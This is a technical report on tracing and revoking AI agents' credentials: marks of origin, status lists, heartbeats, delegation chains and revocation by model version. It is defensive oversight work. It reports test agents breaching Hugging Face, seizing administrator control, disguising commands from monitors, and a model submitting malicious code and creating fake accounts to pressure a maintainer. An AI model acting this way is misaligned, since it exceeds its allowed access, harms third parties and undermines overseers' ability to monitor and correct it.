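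Better monitoring at OpenAI might have helped more than any mark. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after improving its monitors with this incident in mind. Even so, a monitor inside OpenAI could alert staff before the break-in, whereas a mark helps only after an outsider has noticed harm. OpenAI has also changed the default that failed in June, and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In August it was also developing tools for halting test runs across the company.

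### Marks attached by the host network

The network an agent runs on could identify it by attaching a mark of origin to all outgoing traffic, at a gateway the agent cannot control. This would not require the agent to cooperate or the operator to have foreseen what the agent would do.

The simplest version is a reserved block of network addresses. An AI company would send all traffic from its test systems through those addresses and publicly list them as its own, with an emergency contact. Any site could then look up a suspicious visitor in seconds. This works even when the traffic is encrypted, because the sender's address remains visible. But the address identifies only the company, which must then search its own records for the run that sent the traffic.

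A more precise version would have the gateway sign each web request with the company's key and add a code for the run. Web Bot Auth, the signing protocol described earlier, lets an operator sign requests. But most web traffic is encrypted before it reaches a gateway, so the gateway would have to decrypt each request to add the signature or the code. Companies can arrange this for their own test systems, but it would be far more intrusive for a cloud provider to do it to its customers. An outsider could forge an unsigned label to blame somebody else, but could not forge a signature. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. A forged label could cause the same crisis even if the company it named had done nothing.

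The agents' main way out in July was OpenAI's package service, which had legitimate reasons to contact outside sites. A host mark on all of the service's outgoing traffic would have covered the agents' requests too, without anyone having to predict them. At least one stolen file travelled from Hugging Face to OpenAI's systems through the service. The service's hostname was an accidental mark of origin, and Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that the name had appeared in its investigation. A mark is useful only if the person reading the logs knows what it means and whom to call, and it is unclear when Hugging Face first came across the hostname or whether anyone there could have recognised it as OpenAI's.

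A host mark on the traffic that came through the outside base would have pointed to Modal. Hugging Face would have had to ask Modal which customer was involved, and then somebody would have had to find out who was controlling that customer's application. If the records existed, they would have led back to OpenAI's address. Each relay adds another lookup and another company that must answer, possibly at a weekend. The agents also passed data through free public tools such as text-sharing and screenshot sites, and a trail can easily end at a site that keeps few records. Two or three lookups might still take hours instead of nine days, but tracing the source within minutes is realistic only for traffic that comes straight from the deployer.

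The mark also has to be out of the agents' reach. Agents twice gained administrator control of the package service, so they could have removed any mark the service applied. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use. Either way, a separate gateway is a safer place for the mark than any system the agents can write to.

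OpenAI needed the outbound channel that the agents used in July, and attaching identity credentials to traffic on a channel that has to stay open is much easier than proving that nobody can misuse it. I am therefore only partly convinced by the objection that a company careful enough to put credentials on every outbound channel would have been careful enough to close them. The objection is stronger for operators who intend harm, because they would leave the credentials off, and only the cloud companies they rent from could then supply them.

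### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

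The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a case of its own in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). In a July test that the institute ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

In these cases the public reports came from the developer or the tester, which had records of what the model had done. Somebody with those records already knows which instance acted and has to find out whom it affected. Hugging Face could see the damage but had to identify an unknown operator, and a mark of origin helps with that. It could also have helped the maintainer in the British case. Several accounts pressing for the same change look like several people, but if they had all carried the mark of one testing institute, the site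 hosting the project could have seen that they had a single source.

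## How revoking a credential reaches every service

Hugging Face could shut out the July intruders by itself, but the issuer of an agent credential may have to reach thousands of services run by other companies. That makes propagation and enforcement, the last two stages of the exposure window, much harder.

Revocation can be almost instant when the same machine detects misuse and cuts off access. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers planted false credentials behind a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and the systems they use. The gateway revoked the access of any agent that tried one. In one run, three agents used the false credentials within a minute of seeing them. They lost access on first use, and the gateway refused all 58 of their later requests while other agents kept working. Because the gateway both detected the misuse and enforced the penalty, it didn't have to notify another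 company.

### Published lists and live checks

In the oldest method, the issuer signs and publishes a list of revoked credentials, and each service downloads a copy at intervals. The Bitstring Status List, a newer format from the web standards body W3C, gives each credential one bit in a long string, which a service checks to see whether the credential is still valid. A string covering ten million credentials takes up 1.25 megabytes before compression. A service can check a stored copy without contacting the issuer, so the issuer doesn't learn which agents visit which services.

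However, the copy may be old, and every cache between the issuer and the service adds to its age. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, a status change may pass through governance records, a central platform, an indexer and caches at individual nodes. *OpenAgenet* therefore recommends attaching the source, time and freshness of the status to every result. If three caches in a row each refresh every five minutes, a service can be relying on information 15 minutes old even when all the caches are working correctly. Refreshing more often uses more bandwidth. If 10,000 services download the uncompressed list every ten seconds, the issuer has to send 1.25 gigabytes a second.

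A service can instead ask the issuer about a credential each time an agent presents it. The answer is current, but the agent has to wait for it. If ten million agents each present a credential every ten seconds, the issuer has to answer a million queries a second. The issuer also gets a record of which services each agent uses, which is awkward for schemes meant to hide the agent's owner.

Checking signatures more carefully does not avoid this trade-off. A signature and an expiry date show that a credential is genuine and in date, but *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that they do not show whether anyone has revoked it since. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if services check tokens entirely offline, but consulting any intermediary slows the transaction.

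### When the status check fails

A service that cannot reach the issuer has to accept the agent (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

Failing open keeps ordinary business running when the status server is down, but it can disable revocation during an incident. A group of malfunctioning agents may overload the server with traffic, and an attacker can do so deliberately. Every service that fails open then admits the agents it should refuse. If the services fail closed, the same overload stops the healthy agents too. With ten million agents working, a half-hour outage would lose five million agent-hours.

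Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) simulated 1,000 tool gateways in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. With a fifth of the update paths blocked, checking every request live and failing closed reduced legitimate availability by 20 per cent, while failing open avoided that loss. Either way, live checking used 600 messages per gateway, compared with about eight for a system that sent out revocations and repaired missed deliveries.

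*Provable Authority* sets a maximum age for each status check, based partly on the risk of the transaction. Under such a rule, a bank might let an agent read a balance if the last check is an hour old but refuse a transfer if it is more than a minute old. If status checks became unavailable, transfers would stop before balance reads. For containment, this is better than applying one policy to every action, but each service has to rate its actions before an emergency.

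### Credentials that expire

An issuer can also give credentials short lifetimes and stop renewing those of a misbehaving agent. It then has no revocation message to send.

Suppose each credential has a lifetime L and the issue times are evenly staggered. At any moment, the credentials' remaining lifetimes are then spread evenly between zero and L. After the issuer stops renewing, an agent keeps its access for L/2 on average and L at most. With N agents, the issuer handles N/L renewals per unit of time.

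| Lifetime | Mean remaining life | Worst case | Renewals per second for ten million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | about 2,800 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | about 33,000 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | about 167,000 |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 million |

Real agents would renew early so a slow reply would not lock them out. If they renewed five-minute credentials with a minute left, the mean remaining life would rise to three minutes and the load would rise to about 42,000 renewals a second.

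Signing 33,000 credentials a second would occupy only about two processor cores, given that *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) measured about 0.05 milliseconds per signature on an Apple M2 computer. Keeping the renewal service running is harder. Any outage longer than the credentials' lifetime shuts out every agent, so short-lived credentials always fail closed eventually.

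Whether five minutes is short enough depends on how fast the fault spreads. If the number of affected agents doubles every 30 minutes, a five-minute delay increases that number by at most 12 per cent, while a one-hour delay can quadruple it. At the Slammer worm's early rate of spread, five minutes would allow about 35 doublings.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures exposure after a revocation in actions rather than minutes. The number of actions an agent can still take is its speed multiplied by the time left on its credential. If a credential has a minute left, a person clicking once a second can take 60 more actions, while an agent making 100 requests a second can take 6,000. Parakhin therefore proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of uses. In his simulation, a 50-use credential allowed exactly 50 unauthorised actions, however fast the agent worked, while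 a pushed revocation that took five time steps to arrive allowed 500.

The drawback is again the number of renewals. An agent making 100 requests a second would need a new 50-use credential twice a second, and ten million such agents would need 20 million renewals a second. A slow agent could take weeks to use up its 50 requests, so the credential also needs an expiry date. Each sub-agent with its own credential also gets its own allowance. Use limits make most sense for a few dangerous permissions, such as payments and deletions.

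### Pushed signals

The issuer can also notify services as soon as it revokes a credential. The Shared Signals Framework, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines how one organisation sends signed security events to another. The sender can push each event or hold it until the receiver requests it. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines the events, including one for a revoked session. Ganesan's design for keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware uses the same framework. When the identity provider revokes an agent, the software guarding the agent's keys receives the event and destroys them.

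Another draft, Global Token Revocation (February 2026), treats accepting a revocation request and completing it as separate steps, and allows a notice on completion. Liu, Yu and Zhang note that this notice covers only the issuer's side. It does not confirm that every service holding a stored copy of the permission has stopped honouring it.

Pushing a revocation takes only one message per service. But the issuer must know which services to notify, and an agent on the open web can visit sites that have no arrangement with its issuer. A lost message is also easy to overlook, because a service also receives nothing when no credential has been revoked.

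In the same simulation, with a fifth of the paths blocked, a plain stream of pushed events delivered only 80 per cent of revocations. When gateways could also recover missed events from their peers or a shared log, every revocation arrived, and each gateway let through an average of 0.9 further calls from a revoked agent. Gateways that only polled a log every ten seconds also received every revocation, but let through about 50 calls each. With half the paths blocked, gateways that could recover missed events still let through fewer than two calls each, though the system exceeded the limit the researchers had set on messages. The researchers modelled how each mechanism behaves and did not test actual products.

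Revocation can also fail at the sender. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru studied SAGA, a system in which a central registry decides which agents may contact one another. An attacker who controls part of the registry can silently discard an owner's request to revoke an agent. Requiring several machines to agree on every operation prevents this, but it cut throughput for the most common requests to about 1 per cent of its normal level. Having agents send test requests to check the registry's answers kept throughput at about 85 per cent, and monitoring the registry's logs kept it at about 95 per cent. However, these two measures detect a compromised registry only after it has acted maliciously, which may be too late in an emergency.

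### The Drift token theft

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product from Salesloft, to reach data that Drift's customers kept in Salesforce. The customers had given Drift standing access to their accounts, so the attackers needed no passwords.

In this kind of theft, it matters a lot who cancels the tokens. Under OAuth, the platform that holds the data normally issues the token and records which application it is for, so it can cancel all of an application's tokens together without waiting for each customer to act. This is a simple case of revocation by shared attribute. The platform also has to cancel the refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens, or the attackers can use them to replace the access tokens they lost.

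When one platform cancels a tool's stolen tokens, the tool's tokens at other platforms keep working. Suppose 500 companies have each connected a tool like Drift to three platforms, and the tokens are stolen. If each company has to cancel its own tokens, that takes 1,500 separate cancellations. The platforms can do it with three, but only if all three know about the theft.

A June 2025 draft of the Shared Signals Framework already described how to send revocation events between companies, but it was useful only to those that had installed it and agreed to exchange events. Okta, which sells identity products, therefore slightly overstated the problem when it blamed a missing protocol, rather than slow delivery, for companies' failure to coordinate revocation across identity providers. If all three platforms in the example had accepted a common agent credential, the issuer could have revoked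 it once for all of them.

### Heartbeat credentials

Deochake's heartbeat credentials expire unless someone keeps signing for them. He designed them for when an operator shuts down a controlling agent but its sub-agents still hold valid credentials.

1. Every ten seconds, the parent agent signs the number of the current ten-second period. It sends this heartbeat to its sub-agents.
2. When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service gives it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat.
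3. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent enough (a limit of 30 seconds), that the parent signed it, that the sub-agent's credential is tied to that parent, and that the sub-agent's own signature is valid.
4. If the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and services refuse all of its sub-agents.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the method works even if the service loses contact with the issuer. The longest delay is the 30-second limit plus the ten-second interval and any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds, against a predicted 40, and reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth tokens that last an hour. The improvement over five-minute credentials is 7.5-fold.

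He also tested it on GPT-4o-mini agents, with shorter time settings. After he stopped the controlling agent, five workers with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then no more. In another test, he planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, but all ten attempts failed.

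The method fails closed, so lost heartbeats shut out healthy agents. In simulation, losing 10 per cent of the messages caused services to wrongly refuse only 0.15 per cent of attempts, but a complete interruption of 40 seconds would shut out the whole group. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow accepts revoked agents for up to 70 seconds. If a thief copies the parent's signing key, the heartbeats can continue until somebody tells the services to reject that key, which again requires a message to every service.

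A heartbeat shows only that the parent is still running. A malfunctioning parent can keep signing heartbeats, so the scheme works only if someone can stop the parent. To contain an incident when the operator is asleep or unwilling to act, the issuer would have to sign the heartbeats itself. This would take little computation because every agent could use the same signature.

However, the shared signature makes it hard to remove just one agent. Deochake suggests withholding heartbeats from that agent. But its siblings receive the same signature, and if one of them forwards a copy, the excluded agent still passes every check. To prevent this, the issuer could sign a separate heartbeat for each agent. With ten million agents, that means a million signatures a second, the same load as issuing credentials that last ten seconds.

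### Revocation down a delegation chain

Suppose the woman buying a bicycle has a shopping assistant that authorises two agents, a haggler and a payment agent. The haggler authorises a delivery agent, which authorises a courier-booking agent at another company. If the shopping assistant withdraws the haggler's authority, the delivery and courier-booking agents should lose theirs too, while the payment agent should keep its authority.

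One way to do this is to put a reference to the parent's token in every token. Before dealing with the courier agent, a service then checks that agent, the delivery agent, the haggler and the assistant, so the work grows with the length of the chain. Expiry can have the same effect without anyone tracing the chain. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), an internet draft that lapsed in September, doesn't let a delegated credential outlive its parent, so by the time a parent credential expires, every credential below it has expired too. Heartbeats can also work through several levels. When Deochake stopped the top agent in a four-level group of 49, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds.

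Matters get harder when an agent has more than one parent. Suppose the payment agent also authorises the delivery agent, because it has paid for the delivery. Revoking everything below the haggler would now stop a delivery that somebody else has properly authorised. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule for such cases. If G is the network of delegations and e is the one withdrawn, the agents that should lose authority are

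T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where reach means all the agents connected to the original source of authority by at least one valid chain, and the backslash means "except". When the assistant withdraws the haggler's authority, the delivery and courier agents still have a valid chain through the payment agent, so T contains only the haggler. Without the payment agent's link, T contains the haggler, the delivery agent and the courier agent. A company that revokes only its own agents would then miss the courier agent, which runs elsewhere.

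The effect of a batch of withdrawals has to be calculated for the whole batch at once. If the haggler and the payment agent both withdraw their authority from the delivery agent, each withdrawal considered alone cuts off no agent, because the other link remains, but together they cut off the delivery and courier agents. In tests on random networks, calculating each withdrawal separately and adding up the results missed at least one cut-off agent in about 21 per cent of such batches.

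The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 contained an agent with several parents. They replayed 320 withdrawals in which an agent still had another valid parent. Their rule kept the agent working in all 320, whereas revoking the whole branch always cut it off. For a network of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds and checking the signed proof took about half a second. *VERA* covers only choosing which agents to revoke and leaves delivering the revocation to other systems.

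In an emergency, this precision can be a mistake. The delivery agent's second parent entitles it to continue, but the agent may still be compromised. If the haggler has passed it malicious instructions, it may carry them out under the payment agent's authority. It is safer to quarantine every agent the haggler has dealt with, then restore those that are uncompromised and have another valid parent. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept that a stolen key is reason to revoke the whole agent instead of a single delegation.

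### From receipt to effect

A service can receive a revocation and still let the agent act. Liu, Yu and Zhang divide revocation into six stages: the issuer records the revocation, the issuer queues it, the receiver acknowledges it, the receiver stores it, the gateways enforce it, and the agent's actions stop having effect. Many systems report success at the third or fourth stage, before the gateways enforce the revocation.

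Researchers tested the gap between storing a revocation and enforcing it on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways, which controlled access to files and a database. The researchers blocked the link from one receiver to its gateways and left everything else running. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways kept using the old permission, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the link, no calls succeeded.

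The 112 calls were those assigned to the four gateways that missed the update, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. It does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of containment. A live agent given the same fault made 344 calls after its revocation, which changed files or data 145 times. When the link worked, agents made only 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. To find out whether a revocation worked, an issuer should therefore collect a receipt from every gateway and check separately for further effects.

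Revoking a credential does not stop work that no longer depends on it, such as a job the agent has already queued, a timer it has set or a reservation it has made with a supplier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a remote worker can still pick up a queued message and complete the action, even though the agent's program has stopped, its token is invalid and the system has confirmed cancellation.

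The proposed remedy, root-scoped quiescence, means showing that one source of authority can cause no further protected actions. The system first retires the current version of that authority so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each provider then checks actions at the point where they take effect and rejects any that rely on the retired version. Providers also account for their outstanding jobs and match every message sent with one received, because a message in transit is on neither side's list of jobs. Work with another valid source of authority can continue only after the system explicitly reassigns it. If a provider cannot supply the evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not make it a success.

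Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases on a local system, and all came out as expected. A scheduled action still went through in both trials of cancellation alone, and in the one trial that retired the authority without a fence. Adding the fence stopped the same action, even after a restart. These tests support the logic of the design, but no outside provider took part, and many providers may not offer the fences it needs. The method also can't undo a payment or an email that went through before the fence was in place.

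Old permissions can also survive in an agent's memory. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems by storing a revoked policy alongside its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve new software, and the new one prohibited this. Two of the systems marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it and ranked it above the new one. One of the two did this only with a non-default setting. Across nine models, agents using these two systems took the prohibited action in 43.1 per cent of 1,620 trials.

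Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts only reduced this to 37.2 per cent, since nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was out of date. Filtering out revoked records before the agents read them reduced it to zero. The study concerns policies, not credentials, but a service's own AI assistant could make the same mistake if its memory contained a note that an agent was trustworthy. The filter also works only if old records are marked as revoked. When the researchers announced the policy change in ordinary text instead of entering it directly, three of the five systems stored both policies and did not mark the old one as revoked in any of the nine scenarios.

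## Revoking all agents that share a model version or software

A bad update can make thousands of agents misbehave at once. Revoking their credentials one by one means waiting for each agent to do harm and for somebody to report it. Population-level revocation cuts off every agent that shares the affected model version or software, including those that nobody has reported yet.

### Why agents fail together

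Agents with different owners often share a model, scaffold and software packages. If a developer releases a faulty model version, every agent that switches to it inherits the fault. If an attacker slips malicious code into a package, the code reaches every agent that then installs the package. A scaffold that mishandles error messages does so for all its users. Ordinary software fails in the same way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand.

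Nagaraj and Lee call such a fault a common shock and prove that adding more agents does not dilute it. In their model, the harm done by agent k is

L_k = a_k · M · B + ξ_k

B is 1 if the shared fault occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the damage, and a_k is the agent's exposure to the fault, which averages 1 across the population. The last term is harm from the agent's own mishaps, with mean μ. The result concerns expected shortfall, the average harm per agent in the worst share q of cases. If p is no larger than q, then as the population grows the expected shortfall approaches

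M · p/q + μ

Suppose the shared fault has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in a year and causes 100 units of harm per agent, while independent mishaps cause an average of 1 unit per agent each year. Expected annual harm is 2 units per agent. In the worst 5 per cent of years, harm averages 21 units per agent, and a larger population does not reduce that average below 21. Without the shared fault, the average for those years would fall to about 1 in a large population, because independent mishaps average out across agents.

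The proof assumes that the agents' own mishaps are independent of one another and of the shared fault, and that average exposure does not shrink as the population grows. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, because if every new agent ran on different software, average exposure would fall towards zero and so would the excess harm. Nagaraj and Lee apply the result to a bad update or poisoned dependency, which they treat as a trigger that hits the whole population at a time no one chose. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave fitting the model to real deployments as an open problem.

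They conclude that supervisors should limit shared dependence in advance. Revocation leaves p unchanged, but it can reduce M when damage builds up over time.

The share of agents that must be revoked depends on the type of fault. In the simulated groups of assistants described earlier, each early infection led to between 1.3 and 2.1 more. If agents meet at random, removing just over half of them reduces even the higher rate to below one, and the outbreak dies out. A common shock has no such threshold, because every agent the revocation misses continues to do harm on its own.

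### Revocation by predicate

In revocation by predicate, the issuer publishes a condition, such as "model = X and scaffold version below 2.3", instead of a list of agents, and declares invalid every credential whose attributes meet it. The signed notice is a few hundred bytes however many agents it covers, while a list of a million 16-byte identifiers is 16 megabytes.

The procedure has four steps.

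1. The issuer puts the relevant attributes in each credential: model version, scaffold version, main packages, deployer and delegation root (the principal at the head of the delegation chain).
2. The agent's host proves the software attributes by attestation, so that services need not rely on what the agent declares about itself.
3. Each service compares the attributes of every agent it deals with against the published condition and refuses those that match.
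4. After a fix, the updated agent presents a new attestation. It no longer meets the condition, so services admit it again without anyone reviewing its case.

The attributes can be broad or narrow. Chan and colleagues give the examples of a single instance, the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024, and all versions of GPT-4.

To attest a scaffold, protected hardware computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its code and signs the hash with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The issuer then finds the version by looking up the hash in a table signed by the scaffold's publisher. Hashes don't show which version came first, so checking a condition like "below 2.3" requires either such a table or a version number in the signed statement.

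Attesting the model is harder because it usually runs on another company's computers. Measuring the scaffold can show which model it is set to request, but not which one answers. The model's provider would have to include a signed statement with each answer, naming the version that produced it. Services would have to trust that statement unless the provider's machines also attest what they are running. Trusting the provider is probably good enough when it has announced the fault itself and wants to contain it.

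Some agents will not disclose their model version or software. If services treat missing information as a non-match, an agent can escape revocation by withholding it. Treating it as a match is safer in an emergency, but it also shuts out agents that had no duty to disclose their software.

Automatic clearing works for flaws that disappear when the old code is replaced. If a poisoned package has already stolen an agent's keys or planted instructions in its memory, installing a clean version won't fix either problem. In that case, the issuer should also require new keys and a check of the agent's memory.

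### Choosing the selector

The selector is the attribute, or combination of attributes, that the condition names. Each common choice suits a different fault.

| Selector | Fault it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A bad model update | Catches agents whose scaffolds prevent the harm |
| Scaffold version | A flaw in handling tools or memory | Privately modified copies may have no recognisable version |
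| Tool dependency | A poisoned package | Full package lists are long and change often |
| Deployer | A break-in at one company | Misses the same fault at other companies |
| Delegation root | One principal's agents, across several deployers | Fails if any link in the chain is missing |

Suppose versions of a scaffold called Loop before 2.3 sometimes mark a completed payment as failed. Model M-4 responds by paying again, while the older M-3 stops and asks its user. Only agents that combine M-4 with a version of Loop before 2.3 are faulty.

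| Agent | Model | Scaffold | Payment package | Deployer | Root | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M-4 | Loop 2.1 | Paykit 5 | Acorn | Ruiz | yes |
| 2 | M-4 | Loop 2.2 | Paykit 5 | Acorn | Ruiz | yes |
| 3 | M-4 | Loop 2.2 | Paykit 6 | Birch | Osei | yes |
| 4 | M-4 | Loop 2.3 | Paykit 5 | Acorn | Chen | no |
| 5 | M-4 | Loop 2.3 | Paykit 6 | Birch | Osei | no |
| 6 | M-3 | Loop 2.2 | Paykit 5 | Acorn | Chen | no |
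| 7 | M-3 | Loop 2.1 | Paykit 6 | Birch | Haddad | no |
| 8 | M-4 | Forge 1.0 | Paykit 5 | Cedar | Haddad | no |

The possible selectors give these results:

| Condition | Faulty agents caught (of 3) | Healthy agents caught (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model = M-4 | 3 | 3 |
| Loop below 2.3 | 3 | 2 |
| Paykit 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Deployer = Acorn | 2 | 2 |
| Root = Ruiz | 2 | 0 |
| M-4 and Loop below 2.3 | 3 | 0 |

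The combined condition is perfect, but responders would not know that at the start. Suppose the first complaints concern agents 1 and 2. Those two share a model, an old scaffold, a package, a deployer and a root, so the evidence fits every row of the second table. A complaint about agent 3 then rules out the package, the deployer and the root as the whole explanation. Responders could then quarantine all M-4 agents, which would stop the double payments but also refuse three healthy agents. If tests show that M-4 pays correctly with Loop 2.3, and that M-3 works with the older versions, responders can narrow the condition and release the healthy agents.

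The tests have to recreate the failed-payment message. An agent that has never received one tells responders nothing, however well it behaves.

### Intel's recovery from processor flaws

Intel has used a form of predicate revocation for years. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a processor run code in a protected area and prove to outsiders what is running there, which is called attestation. When somebody finds a flaw in the components this proof depends on, Intel releases corrected ones, such as new microcode (the processor's lowest-level software), in a process its *Platform Security Guidance* calls a Trusted Computing Base Recovery. Outsiders can then check by attestation whether a machine has the corrected components.

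The attestation includes a security version number for each component. According to Intel (2021), this number rises when the microcode is updated, although previously a machine that had used SGX since starting up had to restart before the number changed. Intel publishes a list of up-to-date combinations of numbers, and a service compares the machine's numbers with the list. A machine with the old flaw cannot simply report the new number, because Intel certifies a separate signing key for each machine at each security level, and an unpatched processor cannot derive the key for a higher level. A scaffold's publisher could copy this numbering by adding a counter that increases only with security fixes, so that services would not have to interpret ordinary version names.

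The SGX system is much too slow for an emergency. Intel warns that if it changed every unpatched machine's status to "out of date" at once, a service might have to turn away a large share of its users, so it recommends grace periods. Services can receive new status data early or on the standard schedule, which Intel says comes 12 months later. They can also set their own grace periods, even for a single protected program. Because cloud companies need time to patch their machines, Intel describes an outdated status as relatively common after a recovery and accepts that customers may have to tolerate it within limits.

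A grace period makes sense when attackers have not yet widely exploited a flaw, but much less sense when agents are already doing damage. An issuer could use the same condition in both cases and vary its start date, making it immediate for an active incident and weeks ahead for a newly discovered flaw.

The status list can be out of date. The security company Fortanix reported to Intel in September 2024 that verifiers could not tell versions of the list apart, so a service could judge a machine by an old list without realising it. Intel has since published numbers that identify each version, but services still have to check that the number is recent enough.

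### Recalling a model of security key

FIDO is a set of standards for signing in with an authenticator, which is either a physical security key or a device's built-in equivalent. When a model of authenticator turns out to be insecure, FIDO's metadata service lets websites act against all authenticators of that model.

When a user registers an authenticator, it sends an identifier for its model and can add a signature made with an attestation key. The website's server looks up the model and verifies the signature, according to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025). The identifier specifies the exact make and model, StrongKey explains. An earlier FIDO Alliance specification (2018) describes a signed table of contents that servers use to find information on each model. Under that specification, websites can decide whether to use the metadata service and which authenticators to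 accept.

One status code means an attacker can bypass the check on the user, another that someone has compromised the attestation key, and others that attackers can steal users' keys remotely or with physical access. After a fix, the manufacturer can report that an update is available. According to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, the manufacturer must raise the version number if the update repairs a severe flaw, and the website must reject the new metadata if the number has not risen.

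Websites check an authenticator's attestation only once, at registration. In *MDS Validations during Authentication*, a discussion on a FIDO developers' forum, Duboucher says that websites should poll the metadata service about once a day and review their records when a model's status changes. They can then revoke every registered authenticator of that model and notify its users. A website that checks the status only at registration would block new authenticators of a compromised model but continue to accept those already registered.

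Checking a security key only once is tolerable because the key may stay the same for years, but an agent's model and scaffold can change within a week. Services should therefore require fresh attestation at each session and check again partway through long sessions. A daily poll would also be far too slow for most of the outbreaks considered earlier.

### Browsers and certificate authorities

Web browsers come with a list of trusted certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. If a browser maker removes an authority from the list, every certificate that depends on that authority stops working in that browser.

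In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar's records were too unreliable to identify every false certificate, so nobody could revoke them all individually. After the Google certificate came to light at the end of August, the main browser makers withdrew trust from DigiNotar within days. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch government's authority, then stopped trusting those too. This is a strong argument for revoking agents' credentials by issuer or deployer after a break-in, when nobody knows which credentials are false.

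Browser makers can also reject only some of an issuer's certificates. In 2024, after Entrust repeatedly failed to follow industry rules, Google decided that Chrome would by default reject Entrust certificates first logged after 11 November 2024 but continue to accept older ones. This gave websites time to change supplier. An agent issuer could use a cutoff date in the same way if it knew when a break-in began.

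These measures work because a few browser makers can change the behaviour of billions of browsers without having to persuade each website or user. Agent credentials have no equivalent yet.

### Excluding agents without showing services their attributes

A service can check whether an agent meets a revocation condition only if it can see the attributes the condition refers to. In *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), Naor, Naor and Lotspiech describe a revocation method that does not require services to see these attributes. They designed it for devices such as disc players, which hold a fixed set of keys and may never go online to replace them.

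The sender wants to give a new key to all N receivers except the r that have been revoked. Receivers are assigned in advance to groups, each with its own key. The sender chooses groups that together cover exactly the permitted receivers, and encrypts the new key once under each chosen group's key. Cryptographers call this method subset cover.

The simpler version, complete subtree, places the receivers at the ends of a branching tree and treats every branch as a group. Each receiver stores log2(N) + 1 keys, and the message contains at most about r · log2(N/r) encryptions. In the other version, subset difference, a group is a branch minus a smaller branch inside it. This reduces the message to at most 2r − 1 encryptions, but each receiver stores about (log2(N))²/2 keys. The table compares the two for 1,048,576 receivers, with 1,000 revoked and 16 bytes per encryption.

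| Version | Keys per receiver | Most encryptions | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete subtree | 21 | about 10,000 | about 160 kilobytes |
| Subset difference | 211 | 1,999 | about 32 kilobytes |

An issuer could use this method to distribute the heartbeat that keeps agents' credentials valid. Revoked agents would be unable to decrypt the new heartbeat, and services would check only that an agent had it, without learning the agent's model or scaffold. As with any shared heartbeat, an unrevoked agent could still pass it to a revoked one.

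The size of the revocation message depends on where the agents sit in the tree. Suppose 131,072 agents run model M-4. If they fill one branch, subset difference can exclude them all with a single encryption that everyone outside the branch can decrypt. If they are scattered, the message could need up to 262,143 encryptions, or about 4.2 megabytes. A tree sorted by model scatters agents that share a package, so the issuer has to guess in advance which attribute is most likely to fail. Publishing the condition takes less data and is more flexible wherever services can be allowed to see the attributes.

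### Providers' blocks on third-party scaffolds

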